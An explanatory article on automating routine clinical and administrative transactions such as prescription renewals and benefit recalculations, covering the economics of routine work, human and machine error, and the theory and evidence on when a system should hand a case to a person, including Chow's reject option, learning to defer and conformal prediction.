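# Automating routine clinical and administrative transactions, and where human judgement is still needed

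## What makes a transaction routine, and what judgement adds

Many dealings between institutions and the public are formulaic interactions, meaning transactions whose correct outcome usually follows from a short, stated procedure. For example, a surgery renews a prescription, an insurer confirms that a policy covers a scan, or a benefits office recalculates a payment after a claimant's earnings change. For most of their history, clerks, nurses, pharmacists and officials handled these transactions by hand. Software has taken over a growing share, first through cash machines and online forms, and more recently through artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read a request in ordinary language and act on it. The US state of Utah has introduced a trial of AI prescription renewals.

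The standard procedure for a routine transaction works in most cases, but not all. Sometimes it doesn't cover the case, the information it needs is incomplete, or it leads to a result that anyone who knew the facts would reject. Judgement means deciding what matters and what to do in those cases. The hardest to catch are exceptions, which look routine but for which the standard procedure gives the wrong result. For example, a repeat prescription may appear to be in order when a hospital consultant has stopped the drug but the letter saying so hasn't arrived.

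### Rules that someone can write down

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They trace the idea back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. "Routine" in this sense has little to do with how dull or frequent a task is. Driving through city traffic is dull and frequent for many people, but in 2003 it counted as nonroutine, as did reading messy handwriting on a cheque, because nobody could state the rules for doing it.

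This draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation, quoted by Autor and colleagues, that "we can know more than we can tell." A driver cannot teach someone to drive by explaining how engines work. Similarly, an experienced receptionist may hear in a caller's voice that a request for a routine appointment should not wait, but have trouble explaining how they could tell. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, and it limits what can be automated with written rules.

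There are two ways to automate a task that depends on tacit skill. One is to simplify the surroundings until the skill is unnecessary. Herbert Simon, an early theorist of computing and organisations, noted in 1960 that control of the environment can substitute for flexibility. An online form with fixed fields does this by making every request arrive in the same format. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work without having to verify signatures. The other way is machine learning, in which a program infers a pattern from many examples and nobody writes the rule. Autor and colleagues remarked that such software had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. It has since learned to read handwriting, hold a conversation and drive a car through a city, so their boundary between routine and nonroutine work has moved a long way. But the patterns these programs learn are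 themselves hard to state, so a manager can only test them, not read them and object as with a written rule.

The 2003 paper also contains a small model of what happens to the rest of the work when the routine part gets cheap:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Here Q is output, L_R routine labour, C computer capital and L_N nonroutine labour. L_R and C are added together inside the bracket, so computers and routine workers can replace each other, but neither can fully replace L_N. One more unit of nonroutine work yields β × ((L_R + C) / L_N)^(1−β) of extra output, which grows with C. If β is one half, quadrupling L_R + C doubles this extra output. Treating computers and routine workers as perfect substitutes is a simplification, and the argument needs only that computers replace routine work more easily than nonroutine work. American data from 1960 to 1998 fit the prediction.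 From the 1970s, routine labour fell and nonroutine analytic and interactive labour rose, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. This evidence concerns whole occupations and does not show whether any particular renewal or claim was handled correctly.

### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb instead distinguish prediction from judgement. They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one lacks, whether about the present (does this scan show a tumour?) or the future. Judgement is working out how much each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, but people still have to decide what the outcomes are worth.

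Suppose a model estimates a 3% chance that a patient's potassium has risen to a dangerous level. To decide whether to renew the drug that can cause this, somebody still has to weigh the harm of high potassium against the harm of two weeks without tablets. A clinic can do this weighing in advance and set a risk threshold, so that nobody has to make a decision at each renewal. Most automation of formulaic work is done this way, and it works as long as new cases resemble the ones the clinic had in mind.

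Judgement as defined above is somewhat broader than the economists' definition, because it includes noticing that approving or refusing a request is the wrong decision to focus on. For example, if a man whose wife died last month asks for more sleeping tablets, his request may pass every check, but the useful response may be to phone him.

### How people err and how software errs

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by where they arise. A slip is a sound plan badly carried out, such as typing 50 mg for 5 mg. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a clerk answers the phone and forgets to return to the blood test. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended, as when a nurse follows guidance that has been out of date for a year.

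Busy offices lead to slips and lapses. *The Future of Healthcare*, an Oxford study of six English general practices (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), describes receptionists who process prescriptions while monitoring the phones, breaking off for each call and then finding their place again. Software that works as designed does not lose its place. It copies the dose the same way all day, though it will copy a wrong dose just as reliably if a person typed one in.

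A program repeats its mistakes. Suppose a clerk mistypes one renewal in 500, and a program has the wrong blood-test interval for one drug. Over 10,000 renewals, the clerk makes about 20 errors, scattered at random. If 400 of those renewals are for that drug, the program applies the wrong interval 400 times. But a repeated error is easier to find than scattered ones if somebody checks the renewals, and one correction prevents it in every later case.

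A system that learned from examples can also fail on cases its examples did not cover. Suppose a supermarket scale with a camera was trained to recognise fruit from thousands of photographs of loose apples, pears and bananas under shop lighting. That range and mix of cases is its training distribution. (The term applies to hand-written rules too, since their author also had certain cases in mind.) A dragon fruit, which appears in none of the photographs, is an out-of-distribution case. Brittle failure is a sharp loss of accuracy after a small change, often without warning. For example, glare from a thin plastic bag that a cashier would hardly notice might cause the scale to price apples as onions. Out-of-distribution cases and exceptions overlap but are not the same, because the scale might get the dragon fruit right by luck, and some exceptions are common enough to appear in any training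 set.

The usual safeguard is a handover, in which the system passes a case to a person. This is also called escalation, deferral or referral in the literature. Coverage is the share of cases that a system completes without a handover. High coverage is good only if those are cases the system should complete. A wrongful approval occurs when the system completes a case it should have refused or handed over, and a needless handover occurs when it passes on a case it could have completed correctly. Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, so the right balance depends on how serious the consequences of each are.

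People do not catch every error either. They can accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Staff also invent workarounds, unofficial steps that get the job done, when a system fits the work badly. In one practice, Willis and colleagues found staff printing documents that had arrived by email, scanning the paper on a different computer and uploading the scan, although the software could have imported the original file. The researchers could not establish whether this was a workaround or just a habit.

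### A prescription renewal, step by step

If a 41-year-old woman who has taken ramipril, a common blood-pressure drug, for two years asks for her next supply, six conditions must be met.

| Step | What has to be true | Can a rule settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request concerns the patient whose record is open | Yes |
| Active prescription | A prescriber authorised repeats and the authorisation is still valid | Yes |
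| Dose | Strength and quantity match the last authorised dose | Yes, if the record is up to date |
| Interactions | Nothing else she takes makes the drug unsafe | Partly: only for medicines on the record |
| Monitoring due | The required tests are recent and their results acceptable | Partly: it can find the date and the result, and may not fit the patient whose test is late |
| Change in condition | She still needs the drug and can still take it safely | No, beyond asking set questions |

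The first half of the table involves comparing fields, which software does better than a tired person. Drug interactions are harder to check. A program can instantly check ramipril against every other drug on her record, but ibuprofen bought at a supermarket isn't recorded, and taking the two together can damage the kidneys.

Patients taking ramipril also need periodic blood tests of kidney function and potassium. If her test is three weeks late, refusing the prescription would leave her blood pressure untreated, but approving it would mean she takes the drug without monitoring. A practice can write a rule for this too, such as issuing one month's supply with a reminder. That will suit most patients but will be wrong for one who was in hospital last week with dehydration.

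The final step depends on facts that may not be in any record. For example, the patient may be pregnant, and ramipril can harm a fetus. A question about pregnancy on a form makes this fact an input, which is another example of Simon's controlled environment. The form works only for the changes that its designer anticipated.

People have long disagreed about whether renewing a prescription is clerical or clinical work. In the interview study *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, almost all the physicians thought administrative tasks were simpler and therefore easier to automate, and one called them "banal", but none was very clear about which tasks were administrative. They had doubts about automating the prescription of therapy. A renewal involves both kinds of work. In the Oxford fieldwork, a receptionist handled around 80 prescriptions a day,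 double-checking each one and assigning it to a doctor, who signed it.

Chen (2003), in *Refills: clinical not clerical*, a letter to the journal *Family Practice Management*, rejects the view that refills are clerical. The letter responds to an article in the journal by another physician, Jodie Escobedo, on letting medical assistants handle refills under a protocol. Chen objects that a prescription implies knowledge of the state of the patient's condition, the reasons for and against the treatment, and possible interactions with drugs that other clinicians prescribed. These are the last three rows of the table above. Chen adds that drugs that need no such monitoring are already called "over-the-counter", and concludes that doctors should renew prescriptions at office visits, for up to a year at a time. Chen also complains that insurers did not pay for the work that a phoned-in refill created,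 but the clinical argument does not depend on this.

Escobedo concedes in reply that a refill is a clinical event, and that an automatic protocol would be a mistake in an office with an unreliable system for recalling patients. Escobedo's own practice had stopped using refills to bring patients back, and relied instead on a separate reminder system and easy access to appointments.

Both physicians want somebody to look at the patient, but they disagree about whether the renewal should be the occasion for it. Neither offers figures, and two letters are not enough to establish which arrangement is safer. But where the renewal also prompts a review, automating it removes that prompt, and something else has to bring the patient in.

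### Six transactions compared

The same kind of inspection works on the other formulaic interactions below. Prior authorisation is approval that an insurer must give before a treatment for the treatment to be covered. The entries are rough estimates for a typical case.

| Transaction | Clarity of the rule | Completeness of the data | Cost of an error | Reversibility | Would the person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
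| Prescription renewal | High for the record checks, low for changes in health | Partial: symptoms and shop-bought drugs are missing | Usually small, occasionally severe | The drug can stop; harm may remain | Often not: the usual tablets arrive |
| Appointment booking | High | Nearly complete, except for urgency | Small, unless the symptom is urgent | Easy: rebook | Yes, usually by the day of the visit |
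| Eligibility check | High, though with many conditions | Depends on records held elsewhere | High after a wrong refusal | Later payment is possible; missed care is lost | A refusal, yes; a wrong approval, rarely |
| Normal-result notice | High for the laboratory range, lower for what is normal in this patient | The result is complete; the reason for the test may be missing | Usually nil, severe if disease goes unseen | Poor: lost time does not come back | No: good news invites no questions |
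| Prior authorisation | Medium: criteria such as "medically necessary" need interpreting | Often partial, split between clinic and insurer | High if treatment waits or never happens | An appeal can reverse the denial, not the delay | A denial, yes; the reason for it, often not |
| Benefit recalculation | High for the arithmetic, lower for unusual earnings or households | Depends on reports from employers and other agencies | High: debt or lost income | Money can go back; hardship may last | Sometimes: few people can check the sum |

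Transactions are usually chosen for automation because their rules are clear, and by that measure benefit recalculation looks nearly as safe as booking. The two differ in the remaining columns. If booking software puts a patient down for the wrong day, she phones and loses a few minutes. If the benefits office matches a claimant's income wrongly, he may trust the official-looking letter and repay a debt that never existed.

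The last column tends to get less weight than it deserves. People who notice an error will report faults that the system's owners did not think to test for. Normal-result notices lack this check, because a patient wrongly told that all is well has no reason to call. A low complaint rate would then look like good performance.

Practices still automate this work, with some reason. HTN (2025), a British health-technology news site, describes how Elm Tree Medical Centre moved most of its digital administration to hub teams of doctors and advanced practitioners and automated the high-volume, rule-based follow-up of blood tests. The practice first spent time writing clear, clinically sound rules. In such an arrangement, clinicians exercise their judgement when they draft the protocol, before any particular result comes in, and a wrong threshold would affect every patient it covers.

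### How much of the office work could go

The best-known estimate for this kind of work comes from the Oxford study, in which Willis and colleagues concluded that about 44% of administrative tasks in general practice could be mostly or completely automated with technology that already existed.

One researcher first observed each practice for about a week, more than 350 hours in total, and listed 137 distinct tasks across 15 occupations, from receptionist to doctor. Three of the practices were urban and three were rural, according to the project's peer-reviewed paper, *Qualitative and quantitative approach to assess the potential for automating administrative tasks* (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020). The team then set aside the clinical tasks and matched the rest to activities in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that scores occupations on 120 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge.

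The judgement of what machines can do came from a survey described separately in Duckworth, Graham and Osborne's *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*. In the version behind the 44%, 156 specialists in machine learning, robotics and AI gave 4,599 ratings of tasks from the general economy. They rated each task 1 (not automatable today), 2 (mostly not), 3 (mostly, with a human still needed) or 4 (completely). A statistical model, a Gaussian process, related the ratings to O*NET scores on 313 activities and predicted a rating for each task in the surgeries. No expert rated the practices' own tasks, and nobody tried automating anything in a practice.

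The appendix lists scores for all 108 administrative tasks, so readers can reproduce the headline figure. Of these tasks, 48 (44%) score 3.0 or more. None reaches 4, and 42 of the 48 score below 3.5, closer to "human still needed" than to "completely". Many scores are close to the cut-off, so raising it to 3.1 would reduce the share to 29%, while lowering it to 2.9 would increase the share to 54%.

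Some individual scores are even stranger. Printing letters scores 3.6, but printing laboratory labels scores 1.8. Registering new patients appears twice under slightly different wording, once above the cutoff and once below it. Performing medication reviews (3.4) is rated more automatable than processing prescription renewals (3.1), although in a review a pharmacist or doctor considers whether the patient should be on the drug at all. The likely cause is that the model's predictions were based on the average traits of American occupations that do similar work, not on the steps of each task. O*NET's measure of "judgment and decision making" had almost no effect on the predicted score, while clerical knowledge had a large effect, though overlap among the 120 traits may hide part of judgment's effect.

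The study is useful for ranking where to look first, with sorting post and mass mailings at the top. It is much weaker as a forecast of labour saved, because it counts kinds of task and ignores how long each takes. A scanning clerk may spend the whole week on one. Willis and colleagues point out this limit, but elsewhere in the report they describe the result as 44% of administrative *work*. That description also appeared in a workforce plan from NHS England and the government. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, traced it to a Health Foundation analysis, which gave payroll as an example of work that could be automated, although payroll scores 2.6 in the study's appendix, below the threshold for automation.

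There is still little research on this question. A later scoping review, *Machine learning in general practice*, also reported that administrative tasks look highly automatable, but found far fewer studies of them than of diagnosis. The expert ratings also predate today's language models, which can draft and summarise letters, so a new survey would probably produce a higher figure.

Willis and colleagues thought the most serious objection was that exceptions and local context drive several key tasks, and better technology does less to answer it. They had recruited technologists to rate tasks because they thought this took little or no knowledge of the field, but their fieldwork suggests otherwise. For example, one doctor doing the task "Review letters", which scores 3.2, skimmed a nine-page hospital letter for a few minutes, pointed to a single paragraph and said it was all he needed. He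 could discard the other pages because he had dealt with that specialist before.

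## Theory of when to automate and when to hand a case to a person

Some hospital letters take a few seconds to review, while others need a doctor who knows the patient. Renewals, claims and benefit changes vary in the same way. An office can therefore usually automate most cases of a task and hand the rest to a person, but it needs a rule for deciding which cases to hand over.

### The handover rule

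Suppose that on a particular case the machine has a probability p_M of making an error and a person has a probability p_H. An error costs L, and a review by a person costs c, mostly in staff time. If the machine completes the case, the expected cost is p_M × L. If it hands the case over, the expected cost is p_H × L + c. So it should hand over when

p_M × L > p_H × L + c, or equivalently (p_M − p_H) × L > c.

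For example, suppose the machine has a 3% chance of getting a renewal wrong, a pharmacist has a 1% chance, and a review costs £5. If an error costs £100, the review prevents £2 of expected harm, so it isn't worth paying for. If an error costs £1,000, the review prevents £20 of expected harm and is worth paying for. The rule depends on the difference between the two error rates, so even a case the machine has a high chance of getting wrong should stay with the machine if a person would be no more accurate.

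Different errors usually have different costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. With illustrative costs of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, and a reviewer who is always right, the model should hand over a prediction of "safe" when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance exceeds 33%. Similarly, where a wrongful approval is the more harmful error, a prescription system should need much more certainty to approve without review than to refuse without review.

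Yu and colleagues also prove that handing over a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that group than the model is. Because misses were so expensive, their system sent 44% of days to review. The model was right on about 93% of those days, so a reviewer had to do better than that to raise accuracy. When they simulated a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 84.2%, even though they had adjusted the rule for a weak reviewer. If an office hands over the cases with the largest expected saving first, each extra review is expected to save no more than the one before.

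### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow described an early version of the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. This version follows from the handover rule if an error counts as a loss of 1 and every review as a fixed loss d, so that the right-hand side, p_H × L + c, becomes d. If the machine's confidence in its best answer is q, its chance of error is 1 − q, so it hands over the case when 1 − q > d, which means when its confidence is below 1 − d.

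*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where the cost of rejection, d, is 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and hands anything in between to a person. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes, so the machine only has to determine which side of each threshold a case falls on. If d is above 0.5, the machine never hands a case over, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a more general form in which the cost of rejection can differ from case to case.

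The fixed cost d doesn't account for people handling some cases better than others. The rule also depends on calibration, meaning that the machine is right on about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. If the probabilities are wrong, a threshold of 1 − d no longer gives the best trade-off. When they are roughly right, the rule is hard to improve on. Yu and colleagues found that, on new days at the same river, the rule had a cost of 0.416 units a day, compared with 0.567 for their own estimator, which combined six signals of uncertainty.

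### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are exceptions. The machine makes errors on 0.5% of ordinary cases and 40% of exceptions, while people make errors on 2% of ordinary cases and 10% of exceptions. If the machine handled every request, it would make 49 + 80 = 129 errors. If people handled every request, they would make 196 + 20 = 216.

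By this count the machine is clearly better. But if an error on an exception does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the weighted totals are 849 for the machine and 396 for people, so people do better. The ranking reverses once an error on an exception does about two and a half times as much harm as an ordinary one. At a weight of ten, the machine alone would do better only if exceptions made up fewer than about 50 of the 10,000 requests.

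If the machine hands people 10% of ordinary cases and a share f of the exceptions, people handle 980 ordinary cases and make about 20 errors, while the machine handles 8,820 and makes about 44. The exceptions add 80 − 60f errors, each with a weight of ten. The weighted total is about 864 − 600f, which is below 396 only if f exceeds about 78%.

| Arrangement | Errors on ordinary cases | Errors on exceptions | Total errors | Weighted total |
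|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 49 | 80 | 129 | 849 |
| People alone | 196 | 20 | 216 | 396 |
| Mixed, f = 50% | 64 | 50 | 114 | 564 |
| Mixed, f = 78% | 64 | 33 | 97 | 396 |
| Mixed, f = 100% | 64 | 20 | 84 | 264 |

With f at 50%, the mixed system makes fewer errors than either the machine or people alone but does more harm than people alone, and an office that tracked only its error rate would miss the extra harm.

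The 78% threshold leaves out the staff time spent on review. Including it favours the mixed system, because people working alone must look at all 10,000 requests and the mixed system sends them only about 1,100. If the time for each human decision is given a fiftieth of the weight of an ordinary error, the threshold for f falls to about 48%. At that threshold, the office is accepting more harm from errors in return for using less staff time.

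The example also assumes that people spot exceptions among handed-over cases as well as they did when they handled every case. If automation bias or haste raised their error rate on exceptions from 10% to 17%, the mixed system would do worse than people alone, even if it handed over every exception.

### Facts that never reach the system

To hand over 78% of exceptions but only 10% of ordinary cases, a program needs a signal that separates the two, and sometimes there is none. Suppose the patient whose consultant's letter hasn't arrived has the same record as another patient who should stay on the drug. A program that works from the record must treat their requests alike or choose between them at random, so it can't reliably hand over the first without also handing over the second.

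Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, point out that experts often draw on information that an algorithm's data do not contain. They test for this within groups of cases that look the same to the algorithm, which they call algorithmically indistinguishable. If experts' judgements still track the outcomes within a group, the experts must be using information the algorithm lacks. Their method then brings in human judgement for the groups where it helps. They found that algorithms often did better than people on average, but that human judgement could still improve predictions on particular cases, which the method could identify beforehand.

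In the worked example, suppose some exceptions look exactly like ordinary cases, so the machine hands them over at the same 10% rate, while it hands over every other exception. If half the exceptions are hidden in this way, f, the share of exceptions handed over, is 55%. If more than about a quarter are hidden, f cannot reach 78%, however good the machine's measure of confidence. The office can either hand over more ordinary cases, which uses up the staff time that automation was meant to save, or obtain the missing fact, for instance by asking patients whether anyone has changed their medicines since the last supply.

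A system's confidence may also fail to drop when information is missing. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos, and its confidence changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames. A prescription system would have a similar problem if its confidence stayed high when half the entries in a patient's record were missing.

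### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

Other exceptions do look unusual, but a model's confidence is least reliable on such out-of-distribution cases, which limits how much it can help identify them. The model learns both its answers and its confidence from the same training examples, and those examples don't show how often it will be wrong on kinds of cases they leave out.

Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten other measuring stations without retraining it. The model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but Chow's rule handed over only 8% to 36% of them. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a more extreme case when they added simulated cloud to satellite images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule based on confidence still let the models answer nearly every case.

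Confidence measures can become less useful gradually as data differ more from the training data. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested language models that pick out names in financial text. On text like the training data, the model made errors in 34.3% of sentences, but among the 40% of sentences where its confidence was highest, the error rate was below 2%. On somewhat different text, the error rate fell from 58.8% to roughly 15–25% when the model answered only its highest-confidence cases. On the most different text, the model made errors in about 95% of sentences, and no confidence measure separated out a usefully large group of correct sentences. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the same pattern for images, including tissue scans from a hospital system outside the training data.

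These tests all show that a handover rule can work very well in trials on familiar cases and then let through most of the errors when the cases change. An office that sets its threshold on last year's requests would not be able to tell from the confidence scores that this was happening. However, none of the tests used renewals, claims or benefits, where the inputs are mostly structured fields, and several of the changes tested were severe.

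### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how likely the machine is to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) also takes account of the person's record. Its method trains a system on past cases, using the details of each case, the correct answer and the person's answer. The system learns a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the person should answer. If all errors are equally harmful and the burden of review is ignored, the best rejector hands over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

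To learn this, they add one extra output, "hand over", to the ordinary list of answers. The network assigns a probability to each, and training adjusts it to reduce

−log P(correct answer) − m × log P(hand over),

where m is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not. On cases that the person got wrong, only the first term counts, so the network learns to answer them itself. On cases that the person got right, the two terms compete, and "hand over" tends to win where the network finds the answer hard to learn.

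One of their tests used small photographs of ten kinds of object and a simulated human whose mistakes were modelled on those of real online workers. The human alone was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and handed about 48% of the pictures to the human. An alternative that estimated the machine's and the human's confidence separately handed over only about 21% and was right 95.1% of the time.

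Combining a machine with a person can also be less fair than using either alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When the alternative method combined the two, the gap rose to 0.449. An office therefore has to test the combined system as well as its parts.

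The method is consistent, meaning that minimising the training formula leads to the best possible handover rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. This guarantee assumes that past cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, and that the person's reliability stays the same. The rejector can learn that people do better on some recognisable type of case, such as patients who have just left hospital, without seeing the information people use. But it can't learn to identify the cases where people know more if those cases don't look different in the data.

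Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two methods that learn when to hand a case to a person with five that hand it over when a measure of uncertainty is high. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in about 101,000 photographs of the retina. One learned method mostly handed over images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise, it consistently handed over images it would have got right and kept ones it got wrong. Most of the uncertainty methods did better, though one did badly even on images like those in the training data. On photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, every model classified so poorly that the researchers saw no point in comparing handovers. They tested only two learned methods on one main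 dataset, so the results may not apply to learned methods in general.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when performance drops. It did better than standard learning to defer in tests with simulated reviewers. However, it assumes that the cases themselves do not change, and it needs feedback on the reviewer's answers, which an office that renews prescriptions may get months later or never.

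### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses an existing model to produce a set of possible answers with a stated level of reliability. Suppose an insurer's model chooses between approving a claim, refusing it and asking for more information, and the insurer wants 95% reliability. The insurer takes 999 past claims that were not used for training and whose correct outcomes it knows. It scores each claim by how poorly the model predicted the correct outcome, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that outcome. The 950th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new claim, the insurer scores each possible outcome in the same way and keeps those at or below the cutoff. If exactly one outcome remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it hands the claim to a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction in this general way to decide when to withhold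 a prediction.

The remaining outcomes are guaranteed to include the correct one at least 95% of the time if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally probable. As *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the new case is then equally likely to take any rank among the scores. There are 1,000 possible ranks here, and 950 of them fall within the limit. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or uncalibrated, but a bad model will leave several outcomes for most claims, so nearly every claim will go to a person.

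Exchangeability fails if the new claims differ from the old ones, for instance after a change in the law or an influx of patients from a practice that has closed. Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. In the worked example, a 98% guarantee allows 200 misses in 10,000 requests, and all 200 could be the exceptions. An insurer can calibrate separately for groups it can recognise, such as each type of treatment, but it cannot recognise exceptions in advance. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), earlier work proved that a guarantee for each case is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions.

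The guarantee also covers handed-over cases, so the error rate among completed cases can be higher. If the system completes 8,000 of the 10,000 requests and all 200 misses fall among them, 2.5% of its decisions are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) addresses this by controlling the error rate among the answers a language model gives. For each possible threshold, the method measures the error rate on a set of past questions, adds a margin for chance and picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. An office could apply this directly to wrongful approvals. The margin matters because even if 300 past approvals contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. If exceptions make up 2% of cases, those 300 approvals would include only about six.

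### Guarantees when the cases change

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews the theory and concludes that when the cases change, any performance guarantee must either assume something about the change or allow the system to abstain. PQ learning is one framework that allows abstention. The learner sees old cases (from distribution P) with their answers and new cases (from distribution Q) without them. It declines to answer where the two differ too much, and passes those cases on. This limits errors on the new cases and limits how many of the old kind it passes on, but it may pass on most of the new ones.

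Yu and colleagues added a check that measured how far each day's readings were from the training data and treated distant cases as highly uncertain. At all ten new stations it flagged every day, so people had to review everything and nothing was automated. This was sensible given how often the model was wrong, and with a perfect reviewer it was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the ten stations. The check also uses only the inputs. If a new safety warning showed that a common prescription was dangerous, the requests would look the same as before and the check would not flag them.

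Results are somewhat better for milder changes. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports good trade-offs between accuracy and handover across various datasets and types of corruption. But its method passes cases from one model to another, so it doesn't test how a human reviewer would cope with them.

### Passing hard problems upwards

Before they had computers, organisations already had to decide which problems to pass to specialists. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm in which it is costly to match each problem with somebody who can solve it. It is efficient for production workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. Workers then don't need to learn things they would rarely use, and specialists spend no time on routine work.

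If each clerk handles 100 cases a day, settles 90 and refers the other 10, a specialist who can answer 50 questions a day can support five clerks. If the clerks learn to settle 95, the same specialist can support ten. Automating the clerks' work has the same effect on a larger scale, and the people who remain become the specialists.

Staff receive fewer cases, but those cases are harder on average. In the worked example with f at 78%, they receive 980 ordinary cases and 156 exceptions, so about one case in seven is an exception, up from one in fifty. If an ordinary case takes three minutes and an exception takes fifteen, the average rises from 3.2 minutes to 4.6. A manager who planned staffing from the old average would provide only about 70% of the time needed. Targets for cases per hour based on that average would be too high, and would push staff to rush the cases that most need their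 attention.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this kind of model. If the AI has the knowledge of an ordinary worker and can act on its own, people move from routine work to problem-solving. If it has the knowledge of a specialist, some human specialists move into routine work. Leaving the exceptions to people therefore assumes a limit on what AI can do, and that limit may not last. The paper also cites anecdotal evidence that AI in investment banks has taken over tasks that once brought junior analysts into contact with senior partners. If staff learn to recognise odd cases by seeing many ordinary ones, an office that automates all the ordinary cases may have trouble training future reviewers.

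In these models, a worker who cannot solve a problem can ask for help. This fits a clerk who can't find a policy number, but not a prescription request that only looks routine, because nothing prompts anyone to pass it on. The models also assume that anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve all the easier ones. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets people and AI each know things that the other doesn't. Neither then ranks above the other, and together they can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. Prescription renewals are often like this. The program is better at checking drug interactions, but the receptionist may know that the patient has just been bereaved, so sending the request to only one of them loses some of what the other knows.

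In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey the evidence and find that it has so far supported many of the theory's main implications, but they describe the empirical literature as being at an early stage. The evidence concerns firms and wages, so it only indirectly supports any particular way of dividing up claims or prescriptions.

### One shared fault or many separate errors

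Ide and Talamàs assume that every AI agent in their model has the same knowledge, because firms can run many copies of one system. Copies of one system also make the same errors.

Suppose people make errors independently on 1% of a million benefit recalculations. The total will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. Now suppose a program has a 1% chance of containing a fault that spoils every case. It also makes 10,000 errors on average, but in practice it makes either none or a million. In general, the variance of the total number of errors is

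N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ],

where N is the number of cases, p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between errors on any two cases. If ρ is 0, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 100 errors. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 10,000.

The average number of errors is the same, so the shared fault is worse only if harm grows faster than the number of errors, which it usually does. If the benefits office can correct 20,000 wrong payments a year, it can fix all the scattered human errors. A fault that hits everyone would leave 980,000 uncorrected, so even a 1% chance of one means an average of 9,800 uncorrected errors. A fault can also hit the same people repeatedly. A clerk's slip in March is unlikely to recur in April, but a program that misreads irregular earnings will misread the same claimant's earnings every month.

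Shared errors also weaken second checks. If two people each miss 10% of exceptions independently, only 1% get past both. But a second copy of a program that misses 40% will miss the same 40%. Human errors are not fully independent either, since staff who attended the same training may all follow the same outdated guidance, but they overlap less than the errors of identical programs.

The counterargument is that a shared fault is easier to find and needs fixing only once. If an office handles 4,000 cases each working day, or about a million a year, and its staff err on 1% of them, they make about 10,000 errors a year. Retraining one clerk removes only a few of those. A program that mishandles one drug, which accounts for 4% of cases, but is otherwise perfect makes 160 errors a day. If the office fixes the fault within about 62 working days, the program will make fewer errors that year than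 the staff would have. An auditor who checks 100 random cases a day has a 98% chance of seeing the fault on the first day.

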